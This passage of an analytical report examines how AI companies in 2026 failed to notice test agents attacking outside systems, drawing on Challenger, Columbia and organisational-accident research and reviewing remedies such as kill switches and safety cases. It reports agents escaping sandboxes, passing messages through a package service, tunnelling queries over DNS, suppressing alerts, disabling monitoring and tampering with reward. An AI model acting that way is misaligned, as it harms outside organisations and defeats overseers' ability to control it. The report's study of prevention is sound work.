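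METR's investigation couldn't have settled this. Three investigators, one of them from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which had set the period they could examine. METR gives that period as 26 June to 13 July and adds that virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods begin after the internal team's sighting in May.

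How OpenAI investigated the incident was also outside the scope, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. METR's findings are therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about why people at OpenAI let them continue. The public largely depends on OpenAI's own account of those decisions. GM's investigator was arguably less independent than METR, which received free use of OpenAI's models but no other compensation from the company. He chaired a law firm that worked for GM, according to Insurance Journal. But he could question more than 230 people about how they had handled the problem.

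OpenAI's chronology may be incomplete. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in September a coalition of AI researchers said it had found evidence that OpenAI agents were behind an attack on a popular software service in May. If the coalition is right, there was an outside victim before OpenAI received the June alert, and another organisation may have had useful information that nobody connected with OpenAI's tests.

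### When a contractor helps to run the test

OpenAI's disclosure was a warning to other companies. Some researchers at Anthropic first took it as proof that their own approach was safer. But in late July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also attacked outside companies during tests, including an unnamed cybersecurity vendor. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the agents had attacked three organisations, in tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed another case in September.

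Anthropic had been working with Irregular, a startup that helps test AI models. Hindustan Times reports that the two companies had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. This was a simpler failure than OpenAI's, since the agents didn't have to break out of anything to get online.

When two organisations run a test together, information can also get lost between them. The contractor may know how it has connected the machines but not how persistent a new model is. The AI company may know the model well and assume that the contractor has isolated the machines. Each could do its own part carefully without checking the assumption the other relies on. The public accounts don't show which company made which mistake, so it isn't certain that this happened.

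Involving a second organisation can help if both check the same thing. Suppose one tester has a 90% chance of noticing that a machine is connected to the internet. If two such testers check independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will notice. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and notices only 60% of the time, their combined chance falls to 84%, so the company would have been safer with one tester who knew that nobody else would check.

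Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked outside systems during testing. According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not know about the attacks while they were happening. OpenAI missed the signs in an evaluation it ran on its own systems, so a contractor's involvement can't fully explain why companies fail to notice.

The disclosures also suggest that OpenAI's problems were not unique. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the early Bing test, blamed the company for "very bad security" and careless training, but said other AI companies weren't much better. Several companies with different managers and testing methods had failed to notice their own agents attacking strangers. Rivalry may have encouraged them all to hurry, but they also all assumed that a sandbox would contain their agents. People who believed this had little reason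 to ask another department or a contractor what the agents inside it were doing.

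## How exceptions to safety rules become normal practice

People can keep trusting a precaution after seeing it fail, as long as the failure did no visible harm. Someone makes an exception to a rule, nothing bad happens, and the next exception is easier to justify. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An organisation can use up most of its safety margin this way without anyone deciding to.

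### Drifting towards a limit that nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen studied industrial accidents for several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described the way people work as a point moving within three boundaries. The company goes out of business if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

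Managers push for efficiency, which makes financial failure less likely, and employees look for easier ways to do their jobs, which makes overload less likely. Both pressures tend to make an accident more likely. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Under steady pressure, the variations that save time or money are the ones that last.

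Staff can tell when they are tired or over budget, but they usually can't tell how close they are to an accident. Hazardous workplaces have several layers of defence, so breaking one rule normally has no visible effect. Whether one department's shortcut is safe also depends on what other departments have done. Suppose three departments check a product, and each check independently catches 90% of dangerous faults:

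| Quality of the checks | Dangerous faults that get past all three |
|---|---|
| All three catch 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One catches only 70% | 3 in 1,000 |
| All three catch only 70% | 27 in 1,000 |

A department that relaxes its own safety check may believe it has tripled a tiny risk. If all three departments do the same, the risk is 27 times as high.

Rasmussen's main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different parts of the shipping business had accepted too many passengers and overloaded lorries, put the crew under time pressure, and moved the ship to a port where it had to dock differently. Each was trying to run its own part of the service cheaply. Rasmussen thought if the crew's mistake hadn't caused an accident, something else eventually would have.

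The model explains how careful people can together create a dangerous situation, but it can't be used to calculate how fast an organisation will drift. Rasmussen also relied heavily on reports about disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so he couldn't show how many organisations faced the same pressure and stayed safe.

### The O-rings on *Challenger*

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle back through nine years of engineering decisions. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage either ring. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, dealt with the damage like this:

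| Date | What engineers found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | They blamed the putty that shielded the ring, and kept flying |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the backup ring might not seal | NASA stopped counting it as a reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | They calculated that erosion couldn't exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test |
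| January 1985 | Soot had blown past primary rings after the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned 0.171 inches into a primary ring near the nozzle and reached the backup | NASA formally barred further launches, then waived the bar for six flights in a row |

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to meet a schedule. Engineers would report a sign of danger, study it, and officially accept the risk, and the shuttle would fly. They then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted instead of against the original design, which allowed none.

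Each safe landing also seemed to confirm the decision to fly. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot doesn't make the next one safer. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

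On 27 January 1986, the temperature forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning was far lower than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the January 1985 flight. NASA's managers objected that the evidence was weak, since soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its recommendation, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

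The years of exceptions had made it harder for the engineers to argue that a joint was too dangerous to fly, because their own company had repeatedly judged it acceptable. Vaughan thought people at NASA had become so used to schedule and budget pressures that they no longer noticed how much these affected their judgement.

### *Columbia*, seventeen years later

NASA redesigned the joint, but lost another shuttle after a similar series of decisions. During *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and another seven people died.

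NASA's design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed debris. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off the tank in more than 80% of the missions for which there were usable pictures. NASA had come to regard foam loss as a repair job between flights. In October 2002, foam hit a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck *Columbia*. Managers ordered a study instead of classifying the strike as a serious anomaly, and let the study's deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight.

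The board examined money and schedule much more closely than a purely technical investigation would have. The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce had shrunk from about 30,000 to 17,500. NASA had also promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board concluded that the schedule had influenced how managers handled the October foam strike.

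While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. The board noted that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which was difficult without the pictures. Before *Challenger*'s launch, too, the people who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. The people who wanted to continue should have had to show that it was safe.

### The capability trap

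Maintenance is often easy to postpone when time or money is short. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why postponing it can look like good management. In the paper's model, output equals the time people spend working multiplied by their capability, which depends on things like equipment, skills and procedures. Capability declines only gradually without upkeep, so a team that skips upkeep to spend more time working gets more done at first.

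Suppose a team spends 20% of its time on upkeep and produces 0.80 units a month. It then stops all upkeep, and its capability falls by 10% a month:

| Month | Output with upkeep | Output without upkeep | Total with upkeep | Total without upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 2.40 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 3.20 | 3.44 |
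| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 4.80 | 4.69 |

The cut in upkeep looks right for three months. A manager reviewing the team at the end of the quarter would find that it had produced 13% more than it would have with upkeep. Its total output doesn't fall behind until the sixth month.

Resuming upkeep in the fifth month would initially cut the team's output from 0.66 to 0.52, because the team would have less time for its ordinary work. A team that might lose its chips at the next review would find that drop very hard to justify.

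Managers may also misunderstand why output rose. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each employee. Two hours come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and four from skipped training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and applies more pressure when output later falls. Staff learn to hide problems. At one company, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first.

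Repenning and Sterman based the model on more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including semiconductors, oil and cars. The studies support the mechanism, but they don't show how quickly capability declines at a typical company, let alone an AI company.

The model may even be too optimistic for safety work. The team in the table gets a warning in the fourth month, when its output falls below the old level. A team that neglects safety checks might produce just as much as before, so its first warning could be an accident. *The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference paper, applies the idea to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. A bridge can carry normal traffic for years after its owner starts neglecting repairs.

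### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's account of its own training problems in 2026 resembles a capability trap, although the company at least partly escaped it. Models learn by trial and reward in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A badly designed environment may reward cheating or be impossible to solve honestly. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their environments as one source of their agents' misbehaviour.

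Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag, and staff couldn't keep up with the faults. In April the company froze all changes to the environments it was using for its main models. The freeze lasted about a month, during which Anthropic flagged over 10% of those environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

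A broken task might just waste compute, so this doesn't mean that 10% of the training taught models to misbehave. But some of these environments could do harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it shows that they can cause this behavior but doesn't show that they did so in Anthropic's products.

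Anthropic also found that some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the system's flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. This is the part of Anthropic's account closest to what Vaughan described, because reviewers examined a sign of danger and officially accepted it. But Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or why. The reviewers may have become used to harmless flags or had too many to read.

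Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the company accidentally exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the scoring system, and that the same error affected two earlier models. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of one model's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have overhauled its process after finding that earlier error.

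The larger error should have been easy to catch. If 8% of training episodes are faulty, a reviewer who checks 100 random ones has a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one fault. Redwood estimated that a reliable checking process would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's time. It suspected that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all, but it called this wild speculation. Redwood praised Anthropic for publishing the errors and didn't consider them typical of the company's safety work.

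The larger chain-of-thought error at Anthropic is a better example of neglected upkeep than of normalised deviance. NASA engineers knew about the O-ring damage and accepted it, whereas Anthropic's staff apparently didn't know the error was happening.

The freeze is evidence that a company can stop before it is forced to. Anthropic began it months before discovering that its agents had broken into other organisations. It also paused most new features, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Repenning and Sterman found that companies rarely escape the trap, so this was unusual.

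Anthropic admitted that the work had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The pressure described in both accounts came from how fast Anthropic was building environments. Neither account mentions teams competing for chips or budgets.

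### Security warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to top executives and the board, according to the Reuters report as published in The Indian Express. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

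Many of the warnings were about secrets. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. Three people also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had created a weakness.

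Rasmussen's model would predict small, unreviewed changes like these. Each one helps somebody finish a job, and the sandbox appears to work as well as before. But the sources were worried about attacks by outsiders, and nothing in the report links the modified sandboxes to the agents' escape in July.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted places and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The word "now" leaves open whether the three sources were right about the past. In August, according to one source, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. On 3 November it announced another round of security work and, as quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii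 angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, more than quadrupled its rewards for people who report critical flaws.

It is hard to tell whether this was normalised deviance, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen how its leaders assessed the warnings. The leaders may have studied the risk and accepted it, fixed some problems and not others, or paid little attention. They did have at least one clear sign of danger in 2023, when an outsider broke into the company's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only channels open to the whole company.

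The case also shows how a practice can become more dangerous without changing. OpenAI's shared code was so large and complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. In Rasmussen's model, work drifts towards the safety boundary. At an AI company, more capable models can also bring the boundary closer, so a sandbox that was good enough for last year's model may not contain this year's, even if everyone has followed every rule.

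### When companies loosen the rules themselves

A company can rewrite a safety rule instead of making an exception to it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows an adjustment only if OpenAI confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

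Critics objected to the clause, according to Fortune (2025), but there is a reasonable argument for it. If anyone can already get a dangerous capability from a careless company, a careful company may prevent little harm by withholding it. But the careless company then influences everyone's standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 90. If a competitor released a similar system with safeguards scoring 50, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 51. The third condition should prevent most of that drop, but OpenAI's leaders would make the final judgement while losing customers to the competitor.

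A stricter part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for a halt to further development of any model with Critical cyber capability until the company had specified suitable safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it thought Astra might have reached that level.

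Changing a rule just as it begins to apply is worrying, given the history of NASA's waivers. But the old framework hadn't defined the safeguards for this level, so OpenAI had to write them. OpenAI also said it was making its requirements tougher, which fits its decision to pause some of the work on Astra.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a more basic commitment when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one company stops alone, less careful developers may set the pace. This could be true, but every leading company could use the same argument, and then none would stop.

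The companies made these changes openly and gave reasons, so the public could object, which it couldn't do about the O-ring waivers that Vaughan studied. But an engineer who knows that a competitor's launch can change the requirements may have less reason to treat a failed check as final. This is a guess, since no public evidence shows how employees reacted.

The companies' later actions don't suggest a simple decline in caution. Anthropic froze its environments two months after dropping the pledge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes tighter rules since the Hugging Face attack and confirms that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. But organisations usually become more careful after an accident, and the change may not last. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after losing *Challenger*, yet was still flying with a known fault in 2003.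 A few months of caution after July 2026 can't show whether the new rules will last.

### Is it only visible in hindsight?

Most exceptions end harmlessly and are rarely written about. Rasmussen pointed out that people almost never follow rules to the letter. Public employees can even go on strike by obeying every instruction. So after an accident, it is easy to find someone who broke a rule.

Suppose 90% of projects at a company break a safety rule, and breaking it has no effect on whether a project goes wrong. Investigators will find that about 90% of the projects that had accidents broke the rule. Unless they also examine the projects that went well, they could easily conclude that breaking the rule caused the accidents.

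The *Challenger* accident partly answers this objection, because engineers had the important facts before the launch. The commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on all four flights where the rings had been at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the dividing line after the accident. But the night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol had compared only the flights with damage. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern much clearer.

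An AI company could keep similar records. Whenever it allowed an exception, it would write down the reason, who approved it, when it would expire and what result would end it. It would have to do this before anyone knew the outcome, and also record the requests it refused. Anthropic's dismissed flags would be a good place to start. If one in ten of them were correct, a second reviewer who rechecked 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of drawing at least one correct flag.

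The written reasons would help distinguish drift from learning. A company should sometimes relax a rule, such as when a new test shows that a precaution adds nothing. Its case is much weaker if its only reason is that nothing went wrong last time. If exceptions became larger or more frequent between accidents, and the company kept renewing them without new tests, that would be good evidence of normalised deviance. Rasmussen's model would describe the company poorly if most exceptions expired on time and teams under heavy pressure requested no more exceptions than other teams.

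## What companies and laws do to prevent such accidents, and how well it works

A written record of exceptions helps only if somebody has the power to act on it. Companies and lawmakers have tried several ways of giving people that power. How well these measures are likely to work depends partly on whether good management can prevent accidents at all, which people have long disputed.

### Can careful organisations avoid accidents?

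In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several small faults combined, and misleading instruments led operators to reduce the emergency cooling.

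Extra safety devices can add to the complexity. Engineers added a metal plate to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a precaution, and in 1966 it came loose and blocked the coolant. Perrow also doubted that any organisation could combine the opposite styles of management that complexity and tight coupling require. People need freedom to improvise when a complex system behaves strangely, but in a tightly coupled one they have to follow a prepared plan immediately.

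Inevitable accidents can still be rare. Suppose each run of an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. If precautions cut the risk per run to 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 10%. So precautions could be well worth having even if Perrow is right.

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory implied, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, officers diverted aircraft in the air to bases ashore until the crew found it. The next day the officers publicly commended him. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that a shared culture could solve Perrow's management problem,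 because people who have absorbed the same priorities can improvise without working against one another.

Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This should have been an easy case for the optimists, since the military had money and strict discipline, and everyone wanted to avoid an accident. Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there headed for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

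Sagan also found that military units tended to hide or explain away their errors, which made it harder to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. La Porte could reply that decades without an accidental nuclear war are evidence of high reliability. Near misses don't settle the disagreement, because either safeguards or luck could be credited with preventing disaster.

AI companies lack several of the conditions that the organisations La Porte studied had. Carrier crews practise the same operations for years with equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its main model every few months. An AI company that delays a release may also lose customers to a rival, a pressure navies don't face when they delay a landing. Navies keep spare people and equipment, which a company short of chips would probably see as waste.

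The organisations that La Porte studied also tried not to learn about their worst hazards by trial and error, because they might not get another try after the first big error. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but he thought the failures this approach produces were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. If he is right, hiring more careful people won't be enough to prevent accidents.

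The attack on Hugging Face offers some support to both sides. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents used Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. This is the kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow described. But OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual set-up and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. An ordinary precaution that the company already used elsewhere could therefore have made the attack much less likely.

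### Protected budgets

A safety team can lose its chips if leaders are free to move them to another project. A company can prevent this by giving the team a budget that nobody can spend on anything else. After Jan Leike complained that his team had been short of compute, Altman renewed and broadened the company's earlier pledge to the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he promised at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures.

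The pledge's breadth is a weakness because a company could count work it would have to do anyway. If running OpenAI's models took 100 units of computing power, monitoring them at the estimated overhead of 20% would take another 20, or 17% of the total. A company that used its chips only to run and monitor its models could nearly meet the pledge without doing any safety research.

In 2026 companies also moved staff to safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Moving staff is harder to fake than pledging a percentage of resources, because the projects they leave slow down. But leaders can move them back as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. A protected safety budget would need a clear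 definition of safety work and someone outside the product teams who could refuse to let the money be spent on anything else.

Protecting the safety team also doesn't help a product team that loses its compute when it asks for another month of testing. In its post on its reforms, OpenAI doesn't promise that such teams will keep their compute during a delay.

### The right to stop a run

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board but let the run continue. The company has since promised clearer rules on stopping and restarting runs. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This means staff must justify continuing, which NASA did not require before its shuttle accidents.

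The rule can make sense even if almost every alarm is false. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a real breach does 200. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.5%. In the earlier example of a hacking test, an alarm meant a 1.2% chance of a breach, so staff should have paused even though about 99% of such alarms would be false.

Staff who are wrong that often may start clearing alarms too quickly. The rule limits how long they can take but doesn't specify how much evidence they need. It also depends on someone rating the alert as severe. The responders on 27 June might have rated their alert as routine, or persuaded themselves within half an hour that it was harmless.

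OpenAI responded to a smaller breach on 20 September, less than a month after it announced the rule, much faster than it had in the summer, but still took hours. An agent in a training run sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to OpenAI's account, reported in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. This was five times the rule's 30-minute limit, although the rule may not have covered this category of alert.

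In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and Control Room gives it an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether that number is still authorised.
3. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output.

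The last step can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to make fewer checks. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. Researchers therefore don't have to build a reliable off switch into each of their programs.

The job on 20 September took a long time to stop. Control Room's faster switch could have saved hours if staff spent that time trying to shut the job down, but it would have saved very little if they spent it deciding what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

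Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already done. In July the agents ran code on other companies' servers, and that code could keep running after the agent lost access to its model. Someone or something also has to notice the problem before Control Room can help. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

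### Oversight by the board

A company can give the final decision on a model to people who didn't build it and don't depend on it. In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee whose leaders included its CEO, Sam Altman. The company later made it an independent board committee that could delay a release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. After the July attack, OpenAI had this committee oversee the company's review (OpenAI, 2026).

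A separate group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, does more of the regular work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI put this group in charge of all safety governance in 2025, after two successive heads of the team for catastrophic risks moved to other jobs. The group's leaders serve for one year, which brings in fresh views, but a leader near the end of a term may have trouble winning a long argument with an executive.

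OpenAI's nonprofit kept control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit is therefore accountable for how OpenAI tested and supervised the models behind the July attack, and how quickly it resumed. The argument is reasonable, but a board that meets every few weeks can't make a same-day decision about whether to stop a test. It can better judge a release or a large training run, which a company plans months ahead.

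On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of OpenAI shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote that nobody should trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

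It isn't certain that OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. OpenAI said an outside law firm had found a breakdown of trust, and that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because a board can't oversee safety without information it can trust.

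The affair is good evidence that a board's legal power may be of little use if employees' jobs and wealth depend on the person it wants to remove. It is weaker evidence about a board that only wants to delay a model, because employees would keep their jobs and shares.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can help with unplanned capabilities because the team has to write down its assumptions. The team behind the July tests might have written that the agents couldn't reach the internet and couldn't communicate. A reviewer could then have asked what would happen if either assumption was wrong. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

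A case can be weak even when each step looks convincing. If it relies on five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 77% chance that all of them are.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case missed serious dangers, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe. OpenAI's requirement will probably work best if the person who approves a case doesn't need the results of the job and tries hard to find a mistake.

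### Reporting near misses

When several departments each know part of a problem, a shared record of small failures could help someone put the parts together. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

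METR has tried to collect similar information about AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May, before the Hugging Face attack, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR now wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the same models again, which could take months.

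According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and its Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. This lets junior staff bypass their managers, though the decision stays inside the company.

Employees can only report problems that someone has noticed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Anthropic discovered its agents' attacks on three organisations by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. If each attack came from a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including at least one of the three. A useful system therefore has to search every run automatically as well as ask employees to report problems.

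A company's honest reports can also be used against it. OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta then sued the company and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He had good reason to use the number, because he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, but a rival could conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. Lawmakers could copy aviation and protect companies that promptly report minor failures, without excusing negligence that causes harm.

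### Outside assessors

Outsiders don't have to compete for the company's chips, and they may spot things that employees have stopped noticing. The best evidence comes from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI could also remove sensitive information from the public summary, and the researchers couldn't disclose that information independently.

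In September Altman promised that outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit of the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
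| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

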